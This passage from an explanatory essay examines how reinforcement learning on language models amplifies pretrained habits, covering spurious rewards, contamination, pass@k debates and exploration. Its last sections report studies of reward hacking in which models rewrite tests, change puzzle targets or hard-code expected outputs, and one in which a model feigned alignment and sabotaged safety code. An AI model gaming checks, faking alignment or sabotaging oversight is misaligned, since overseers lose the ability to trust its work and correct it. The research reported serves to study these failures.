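Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's pretraining data, so no outsider can trace the model's behaviour to particular documents. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models on public data. The data combined general mathematical text with up to three sets of worked problems, each in a recognisable style. TinyGSM writes solutions as short Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 uses Python in a different layout, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on school-level word problems and tracked which style they used.

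In most runs, one style quickly replaced the others:

| Parameters | Worked problems in pretraining | Style that took over |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | TinyGSM code |
| 1 billion | All three sets | Ordinary language |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, plus OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 4 times | TinyGSM code |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, plus OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 8 times | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
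| 1 billion | TinyGSM, plus OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 4 times | OpenMathInstruct1 code |

The style that was most common at the start didn't always stay that way. In the third row, the model began with 62 percent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 percent in the TinyGSM style, but TinyGSM became dominant during the first pass through the training problems. The growth equation from the last section can account for this. If the other 10 percent of answers were always wrong, the mean reward would be 0.62 times the accuracy of the OpenMathInstruct1 style plus 0.28 times the accuracy of the TinyGSM style. If TinyGSM answers were more than about 1.36 times as accurate as OpenMathInstruct1 answers, the OpenMathInstruct1 style would be below the mean and would start losing probability immediately.

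The fourth row is harder to explain. This model began with a similar mix of styles, and TinyGSM was again more accurate, yet OpenMathInstruct1 became dominant and overall accuracy suffered. According to the growth equation, the more accurate style should eventually dominate, so either the styles' accuracies changed during training or training stopped too early.

A change in accuracy seems the more likely explanation for the larger model in the second row. Ordinary language was its rarest style at the start and was less accurate than TinyGSM code, but it still became the model's main style. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning to answer correctly in ordinary language, while smaller ones depend on simple code. The growth equation treats each strategy's reward as fixed, but a real model can get better at a strategy with practice. A count of the model's first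 answers doesn't show how much it could improve at each style.

Switching to a single style brought the largest gain in single-attempt accuracy. But for the small model trained on all three sets, pass@64 fell slightly by the end. Making the KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some ordinary-language answers and prevented that fall, with similar single-attempt accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues instead repeatedly fine-tuned the original model on its own correct answers, it shifted only mildly toward one style, perhaps because every round restarted from the same pretrained model.

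### When random rewards help

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what pretraining has taught, even a poor reward might improve a model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *Spurious Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and gave each answer a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

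These rewards rarely helped Meta's Llama models or the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. To find out why, Shao and colleagues examined how the models solved problems. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers. It had no way to run the code, so it wrote the output itself, often correctly. It got 61 percent of problems right when it wrote code and 28 percent when it didn't. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 96 percent.

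Several experiments suggest that this coding habit contributed to the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Rewarding boxed answers stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when responses containing Python earned no reward. But rewarding wrong answers only when they contained no Python raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so the habit can't be the only cause.

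The strategy a model uses most often may not be its most accurate one. A fine-tuned OLMo model wrote code in 98 percent of its answers, but only 21 percent of those answers were correct, compared with 40 percent of its answers in ordinary language. Rewards that had made this model worse improved it once they also required answers without Python.

### How can a coin flip favour one habit over another?

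Coin-flip rewards favour no kind of answer on average, so they shouldn't reinforce any habit. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can move the policy. When the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one rises above 1 + ε, GRPO stops raising the probability but can still lower it, and when the ratio falls below 1 − ε, GRPO stops lowering the probability but can still raise it.

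*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with ε = 0.2. A token with a probability of 50 percent reaches the clipping limits at 40 and 60 percent, and their effects roughly balance. A token with a probability of 85 percent reaches the lower limit at 68 percent but can never reach the upper one, which would be 102 percent. Random rewards can therefore raise its probability on average, and the model drifts toward what it was already likely to write.

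When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably produced gains, though some runs still improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the improvement. They calculated limits on the bias from clipping and concluded that it is too weak to provide a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes a model more confident in its usual answers, but that alone doesn't make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, which suggests the effect isn't limited to one model family.

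### A useful habit, or remembered answers?

The main rival explanation is data contamination, meaning that the test problems and their answers were in the pretraining data. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. From that alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 percent. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any of the questions.

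Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have memorised. Accurate rewards steadily improved its performance, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model recall MATH-500 answers it had memorised during pretraining. This is good evidence that random rewards didn't improve the model's mathematics in general. But long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model, and its code habit may help less with arithmetic.

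Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the network. After training with incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave higher probability to the right answers on MATH-500 but became worse at predicting the full text of problems and answers. Llama and OLMo became worse at predicting both. Yan and colleagues traced the effect in Qwen to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken the gain by adjusting particular units there. However, they classed a problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, a test that would also select problems the model solved by switching to a better strategy.

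Contamination does not easily explain the results on another test, MinervaMath. Yan and colleagues found that spurious rewards changed Qwen's performance most on MinervaMath and one other test. Yet when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen truncated versions of MinervaMath's 272 problems, it completed only one exactly. The model might have memorised answers without the exact wording of the questions, but the completion test gives no evidence of that.

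Some of the gain may come from how researchers measured the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported starting scores well below those in official or standardised evaluations. Better prompts and answer formats could have produced part of the improvement without training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher on MATH-500 when they removed the standard chat formatting, and that much of the apparent gain from training only raised it to that level. *Spurious Rewards* also reports that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the model's starting score.

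The habit and memory explanations probably overlap. When Qwen completed truncated problems from memory, its answers sometimes included Python code, so a prompt or reward that encourages code might also help it recall a stored solution. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which simple recall of answers can't explain. But it stopped using code when they rewrote the same problem with a different story. The model may have learned methods tied to familiar wording, something between a general skill and a memorised answer.

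Memory is very likely responsible for part of the gain on MATH-500, but it doesn't easily explain the gains that Chen and colleagues report in Llama. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic problem, but not on the other tasks it tested. Whether a random reward helps seems to depend on how well a model's existing habits suit the task. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using such rewards as a control. If a random reward improves a model almost as much as a new reward does, most of the improvement can't be due to what the new reward measures.

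## Can reinforcement learning find what the pretrained model almost never does?

In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, training mostly amplified a style of answer the model had already learned. Reinforcement learning would be more powerful, and harder to predict, if it could also teach a model to do things it almost never did before. The discovery formula implies that a few test answers reveal little about rare abilities, so researchers sample a model hundreds of times on each problem, before and after training, and compare which problems it solves at least once.

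### What pass@k measures

A model's pass@k on a problem, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, follows from the discovery formula, with the model's success rate as p and k as the number of attempts. Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at the first but worse at the second:

| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
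|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model does about eight times as well. The original model overtakes it at k = 18 attempts per problem, because with that many attempts it usually solves the first problem and sometimes the second. If training had instead made an unsolvable problem solvable without lowering the success rate on the other, the trained model would have stayed ahead at every k.

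Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n answers, counting the correct ones and calculating the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, the estimated pass@2 is 50 percent, because three of the six possible pairs include the correct one.

### Base models that overtook their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On MinervaMath, the 32-billion-parameter base model led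 by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and tested it on those problems, on 821 others from the same set and on MATH-500. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent:

| Training steps | Training problems | Other Omni-MATH problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
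| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

After 450 training steps, the model answered its training problems correctly more than four times as often as before, but it solved fewer of them within 256 attempts. The losses are only a few points, though, and they don't appear everywhere. In a comparison of six training algorithms, the models trained with each one scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 when given 256 attempts. The evidence that training failed to widen the set of problems the model could solve is stronger than the evidence that training always narrowed that set.

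Of the 30 questions on AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 programming problems, another model solved 23 before training and 20 afterwards, including one it had not solved before. For two AIME questions, Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers. Those answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to give.

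Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning methods can teach. Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's worked answers did raise its results at every k, so small models had room to learn more. They contrast the limit they found with programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and was not limited by a base model. Language offers far more possible actions than Go, and a language model that strays from its prior mostly writes nonsense and gets no reward.

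### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A model can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once over hundreds of attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this inflates base models' scores at large k. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are both correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than its base model at every k they tested, up to 1,024.

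They also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20 percent of its attempts, sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time, and flawed reasoning does so 10 percent of the time. The mean reward is 0.26 and its standard deviation is about 0.44. In GRPO, attempts with sound reasoning then have an average advantage of

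(0.90 − 0.26)/0.44 ≈ +1.46,

and those with flawed reasoning have an average advantage of about −0.36. Training makes sound reasoning more common overall, even though each lucky answer with flawed reasoning still gets a boost. Wen and colleagues prove this for large groups of answers, assuming that sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to produce a right answer.

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned a language model to predict the best chess move directly and then applied reinforcement learning. The model played better than those they had prepared in other ways, but its reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. If the move doesn't depend on the reasoning, rewarding good moves does little to improve the reasoning.

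The new measure counts against only part of the original claim. Yue and colleagues had already checked by hand the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems (school-level word problems) that their models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky answers may account for much of the base models' lead in mathematics, but base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

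### Longer training

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They also added a KL penalty and periodically replaced its reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so that the penalty wouldn't keep the model close to its starting point. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt.

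This evidence challenges Yue and colleagues' claim more directly because it comes from the ordinary pass@k test and includes problems that only the trained model solves. But Wen and colleagues point out that the ProRL team also acknowledged losses in pass@k. Wen and colleagues cite another trained model that improved on its base up to k = 1,024, with a lasting lead on a set of recent programming problems. Together, these cases are good evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning can't extend what a model solves within a realistic number of attempts.

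Repeated failures can't prove that the starting model had no chance of success. If a model fails 256 times on one problem, its success rate on that problem could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. If it fails 256 times on each of 100 similar problems, its average success rate is probably below about 0.012 percent. Going from that rate to regular success is a huge practical change, but the starting model may already have been able to write the solution.

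### Chess moves from the bottom of the list

Chess lets researchers track a rare correct move throughout training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. Each puzzle had a single best move at every turn, and a model earned a reward of 1 only if it played the whole solution.

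The team estimated the probability that one model with 50 million parameters would play each legal move, before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, correct moves more often rose into the top three from a probability below 5 percent, but the model also more often became more confident in a wrong move it already favoured.

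In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95 percent probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning then made the correct move the most likely, though a different wrong move kept a substantial share.

Sharpening the model's existing preferences is a poor description of what training did on individual puzzles. If training had only sharpened them, as a lower temperature does, raising all the old probabilities to one fixed power would roughly give the new ones. After 750 steps, the best such power closed only 17 percent of the gap between the old and new policies, by the team's measure.

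However, a move with a probability just below 5 percent is still easy to find by sampling. A move with a 4 percent chance appears at least once in 48 percent of groups of 16 attempts and in 93 percent of groups of 64, so most pass@k tests would have counted such a puzzle as solvable before training. The chess results are therefore compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. For the larger chess models, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but left pass@16 nearly flat, as we would expect if newly found correct moves and strengthened wrong ones partly cancelled out.

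Pretraining still mattered a great deal. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining almost always scored higher on puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. Training also led the models to consider more alternatives at each turn without looking further ahead.

Other chess experiments show similar limits. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), every language model levelled off far below expert strength, apparently because pretraining had taught it too little about chess. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports consistent gains from reinforcement learning on beginner and intermediate puzzles, but small gains or losses on expert ones.

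### Starting reinforcement learning earlier

The order of training stages may also affect how much a model discovers. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They applied reinforcement learning to some copies directly and to others after supervised fine-tuning.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 percent and substantially raised pass@32. Training the model to imitate worked solutions first also raised pass@32, but the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it slightly while continuing to raise pass@1. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a model that has already seen solutions to the training questions has less left to discover, so reinforcement learning mainly refines what the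 model knows.

Earlier fine-tuning can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results. In their mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning also started directly from base models, and the base models still scored higher at large k. The two groups' results may differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32, while many of Yue and colleagues' base models overtook the trained models only at larger k. Another possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining already included many worked solutions, which would fit the evidence that one Qwen model had memorised parts of MATH-500.

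Direct reinforcement learning also had limits. Some runs from early copies failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the reported scores exclude those runs. Gains were weaker on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the pretraining data increased those gains much more than making the model four times as large. When the team had about 23 worked solutions for each problem, imitation alone beat direct reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32. The worked solutions gave the model approaches that its own attempts hadn't found.

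### Why poor coverage makes search expensive

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that a starting model that rarely gives good answers makes learning slow for a broad class of algorithms. They measure coverage with a coefficient C, the largest value over all answers of

(best policy's probability of the answer) / (starting model's probability of the answer).

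C is roughly the number of answers a learner must draw from the starting model before it finds a good one by chance, so a high C means poor coverage. If the best policy gives some answer half the time and the starting model gives it once in a million attempts, C is at least 500,000.

Foster and colleagues consider any algorithm that learns about possible answers only by sampling from the model or from adjusted versions of it. In a sufficiently complex model, the number of samples must be at least on the order of

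the smaller of C and e^(R/β),

unless the algorithm scores a sizeable share of all possible answers. R is the range of the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The second term appears because the penalty limits how much more likely the best policy can make any answer. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is a factor of about 22,000.

The proof imagines a single high-reward answer hidden among a vast number of others. The learner can sample from the starting model until the answer turns up, which takes about C attempts. It can also adjust the model's parameters in the hope of making the hidden answer likely, but only a tiny fraction of settings do so, and the number it must try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. (The precise bound includes a term for this second route, which is why it requires a sufficiently complex model.)

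Good exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that must be scored. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many answers but at first gets scores only for those whose features differ enough from the ones already scored. It learns from those scores to predict rewards, then uses the predictions to choose among further answers. The number of scores it needs doesn't grow with C, although the number of answers it must generate does.

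Exploring one step at a time can also reduce how much a learner has to generate. In the chain of twenty choices, a coin-flipping agent takes the correct path about once in a million tries but makes each choice correctly half the time, so the ratio is about a million for the whole path and only 2 for each choice. Foster and colleagues prove that, under stronger assumptions, if a learner can resume from a partial answer, the amount it has to generate depends on its coverage of single steps instead of whole answers. Go-Explore benefits from a similar ability when it returns to places it has saved.

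These proofs cover simplified models in which the features stay fixed and only the weights on them change. Reinforcement learning on a real language model also changes its features, and a habit the model learns on easy problems can make a good answer to a hard one more likely. In the key-and-hammer puzzles, for example, a model learned to switch tools on an obstacle where it had never tried switching. Training on easier or related problems can therefore improve coverage before the model trains on the hard ones.

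### Rewarding answers that differ inside the model

The bonus in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* is a practical attempt to get a model away from its usual answers. The researchers turn each answer into a list of numbers, h, by averaging the activity in the model's last layer over all its tokens. For a group of answers, the bonus is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + (sum of hhᵀ over the group).

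Here, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The bonus is large when few other answers in the group have similar features. Suppose three answers have the features (1, 0), a fourth has (0, 1), and λ = 1. The first three each get a bonus of 0.25 and the fourth gets 0.5. Unlike a count of exact answers, this measure can treat two differently worded solutions as nearly the same.

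The team added a weighted version of this bonus to the usual reward while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. On AIME 2024, the resulting model solved as many questions with 80 attempts per question as the ordinary GRPO model did with 256. The ordinary GRPO model fell behind the original model when both had many attempts per question, while the model trained with the bonus matched or outperformed the original.

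On MATH problems, the new model's answers were also less probable under the original model, whereas answers from a model trained with ordinary GRPO were more probable. This suggests the bonus moved the model away from its usual answers. But unusual wording also makes an answer less probable, and AIME has only 30 questions, so these results don't prove that the model learned new methods.

The researchers also used the measure without any training, to choose which answers from a large pool to check. Stronger models usually found a correct answer with fewer checks, while some of the weakest gained nothing or did worse. With a protein-design model, the average number of checks before finding a plausible design fell from 240 to 6.7, although the checks used computed scores instead of laboratory tests. The method still had to choose from 2,048 generated designs, so, like SpannerSampling, it reduced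 the amount of checking but not the amount of generation.

### A proof with a new construction

All these language-model experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on problems whose answers people already knew. The AI-generated mathematics of late 2026 comes from much stronger systems. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in the theory of computation, along with a computer-checked version. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving problems with no known fast general method. Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

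Present AI systems can therefore produce important ideas that their human-written training text didn't contain, so language models can do more than repeat or lightly rearrange known solutions. But the pass@k dispute is about how a trained model compares with its own starting model, and the proof doesn't provide that comparison. Pretraining, reinforcement learning, long reasoning, many parallel attempts and automatic checking could each have contributed. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require giving the starting model the same tools and computing budget and seeing whether it ever found the construction.

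A long proof can also be new even if every step is fairly ordinary. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 correct steps and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The model would complete the proof about once in 2 × 10^22 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99.9 percent, the model completes it in 37 percent of attempts. The model could then do something it would never have done in practice before, even though training only made familiar steps more reliable.

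### How rare is "almost never"?

Whether a model can discover a rare behaviour depends on the number of attempts as well as on its probability. The table gives the expected number of appearances if the probability stays fixed:

| Chance per attempt | 1,024 attempts | 5.3 million attempts (R1-Zero's training run) | 10 billion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 5,300 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 5.3 | 10,000 |
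| 1 in a billion | 0.000001 | 0.005 | 10 |
| 1 in 2 × 10^22 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

A test with 1,024 attempts would usually miss both the one-in-a-million and the one-in-a-billion behaviour. A run with 10 billion attempts would probably find both, though it might need to see the rarer one more often before learning it reliably. Direct sampling could not realistically find the last behaviour on any of these budgets, even though its probability is nonzero. A model could still reach it if training first made some intermediate steps more likely.

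Sampling settings can make a rare answer impossible. Yue and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. The top-p rule limits each step to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 percent. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent. The lower temperature changes these to about 98, 2 and 0.05 percent, and the top-p rule then removes the second and third tokens. An answer that begins with either of them would never appear in testing, but the same model could produce it in training at a temperature of 1 without the top-p rule.

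## Does the starting model decide whether and how an agent cheats?

The discovery formula applies to cheating as much as to any other rare behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the same reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code. In this puzzle from the first section, a model can either reach the target number honestly or tamper with the problem and test files. The researchers told the models that they would earn a reward only if the test passed, and didn't mention cheating.

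Only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at solving the puzzle, even though cheating would have earned the full test reward on every problem they failed.

The runs were fairly short. With 4,000 problems, eight attempts at each and five passes through the data, each model made at most 160,000 attempts. A cheat with a fixed one-in-a-million chance per attempt would have had only about a 15 percent chance of appearing even once. The six honest models may have had some lasting resistance to cheating, or they may just not have tried it often enough to learn it.

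### Fewer than 200 cheating examples

Khalifa and colleagues then changed the starting models. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write about 16,000 attempts at the puzzle, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes tampered with the files without being asked to. Developers commonly filter data this way, but the filter can't remove successful cheats, because those pass the test too. About 1.2 percent of the attempts they kept, or roughly 190, included this kind of tampering.

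The researchers fine-tuned the six honest models on these examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. At the start, all six still almost never cheated. But cheating generally took hold within about 100 training steps, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B it peaked at 80 to 90 percent of attempts. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model with 7 or 8 billion parameters that hardly cheated at all. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in its earlier training may explain this, but they didn't test that.

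A short test before reinforcement learning would not have distinguished the models that later cheated from the one that didn't, because a cheat too rare to show up in that test can still occur many times in 160,000 attempts.

Some models might have resisted because they had seen too few cheating examples, or because honest examples outnumbered the cheating ones. To study the proportion alone, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 percent showed cheating. They fine-tuned three models with about 3 billion parameters on each set. In all three, cheating took hold latest with the 5 percent set. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating in about 80 percent of attempts whichever set it had seen, so the proportion affected only the timing. With the 5 percent set, Qwen2.5-3B reached only about 19 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B about 40 percent. Both reached 45 to 52 percent with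 the other two sets.

The results for Llama-3.2-3B suggest that the proportion of cheating examples matters more than the number. The model cheated far more after seeing 100 cheating examples among 2,000 than after seeing about 190 among 15,599. But the larger set also gave it much more practice at solving the puzzle honestly, and a model that can solve a problem gains nothing by cheating on it. Such practice may also explain why Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60 percent of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only about 19 percent when it had first studied a set that was 95 percent honest. Even a set that includes cheating examples can apparently reduce cheating if it teaches a weak model to do the task.

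### Rewriting the test or changing the problem

The two models that Khalifa and colleagues examined most closely cheated in different ways. In one puzzle, the goal was to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's examples, rewrote the test so that it always passed and submitted an empty expression. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had been trained with reinforcement learning alone, tried three sums, got 175 from the last one and changed the target to 175.

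Nearly all of the 7B model's cheats disabled the test, while all of the 3B model's cheats changed the target. The 7B model probably copied its method from its o4-mini examples, which sometimes overrode the test. The 3B model probably found a method close to what it was already doing, since it only had to edit the target number when its expression didn't match. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

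The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems, in a different form. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks, and showed them some of the tests. Another language model then judged which passing solutions were cheats. The share of passing solutions judged to be cheats rose from 4 percent before any of this training to 41 percent afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A typical cheat returned the expected answers to the visible tests without computing anything. The models had apparently learned a general habit of aiming at the test, and how they did so depended on the task.

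### Teaching a model about cheats before training

Developers have also deliberately trained models to cheat to study what happens. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. The early tasks rewarded telling users what they wanted to hear, and a later one rewarded falsifying a checklist. They then tested the model on a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model that had skipped the series did so in none of 100,000.

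These rates are still low, but they make discovery much more likely. At 45 in 32,768, a group of 16 attempts has about a 2 percent chance of including the behaviour, so it would appear many times in a training run with thousands of groups. The untrained model's rate was probably below 3 in 100,000.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) used a setup closer to real training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic continued a model's pretraining on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's production training. The model learned to use the cheats and also began to misbehave in unrelated settings. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code meant for AI safety research.

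The model had read about the cheats in the documents, so the experiment can't show how often an unprepared model would have found them. It does show that reading about a cheat can be enough preparation, even without examples of a model carrying it out.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with openly available models and competitive programming tasks. Their models also learned to cheat consistently, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent, with low rates on all but one test. Giving a model knowledge of cheats therefore seems to lead reliably to cheating, while what else it learns seems to depend more on the model and its training.

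A model's understanding of its reward may also be a better warning sign of cheating than its behaviour. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) used direct probes to test whether partly trained models understood the difference between the proxy reward and the true one. Models that scored higher on these probes went on to cheat more and sooner, even among those that rarely cheated when tested. The scores rose about 40 training steps before the cheating did.

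### Able to cheat, but not inclined to

A model capable of cheating may still rarely do it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Some are trivial, such as adding a particular phrase as a comment. A harder one involves submitting code that alters the inputs the checker uses to compute the expected answers. Each problem description includes a hint disguised as a specification, a log or an error message.

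EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used several forms of reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless they were explicitly prompted to look for exploits. In one run, measured cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent cheats were genuine attempts at a solution that were faulty but passed an inadequate test.

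The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35 percent of them. When it didn't ask, GPT-OSS-20B still cheated in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5 percent. After training on the same examples, the two models were about equally able to cheat, but GPT-OSS-20B was much more likely to do it unasked. A test that asks for exploits would miss this difference.

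EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models learned to cheat so slowly because they tend not to carry cheating over to new problems. The task design may also have contributed. The 26 exploits are spread over 750 problems, so each applies to only about 29 of them. A model that discovers one cheat gets few chances to use it again, whereas in Countdown-Code the same edit to the test works on every problem.

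Other experiments with Qwen3 support that second explanation. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on coding problems. In most of these runs, the model could pass every problem with the same trick, writing its own version of the test function, and cheating often became dominant. It would therefore be far too broad to conclude from EleutherAI's runs that Qwen models don't learn to cheat.

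Deng and colleagues also found that the starting rate of cheating doesn't determine when cheating takes over. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were cheats. Some models that cheated more at the start reached onset later than models that cheated less. With the same starting model, onset varied with the order of the problems, other training settings, and chance. They repeated the same training recipe ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by about 24 percent on average.

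### Quirks planted in a judge

Many tasks have no test that a program can run, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. The judge scores each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. These judges can have biases, such as giving higher scores to long or flattering answers, and a model in training may learn to exploit them. In real training, it is hard to tell which biases a judge has or when the model began to exploit them.

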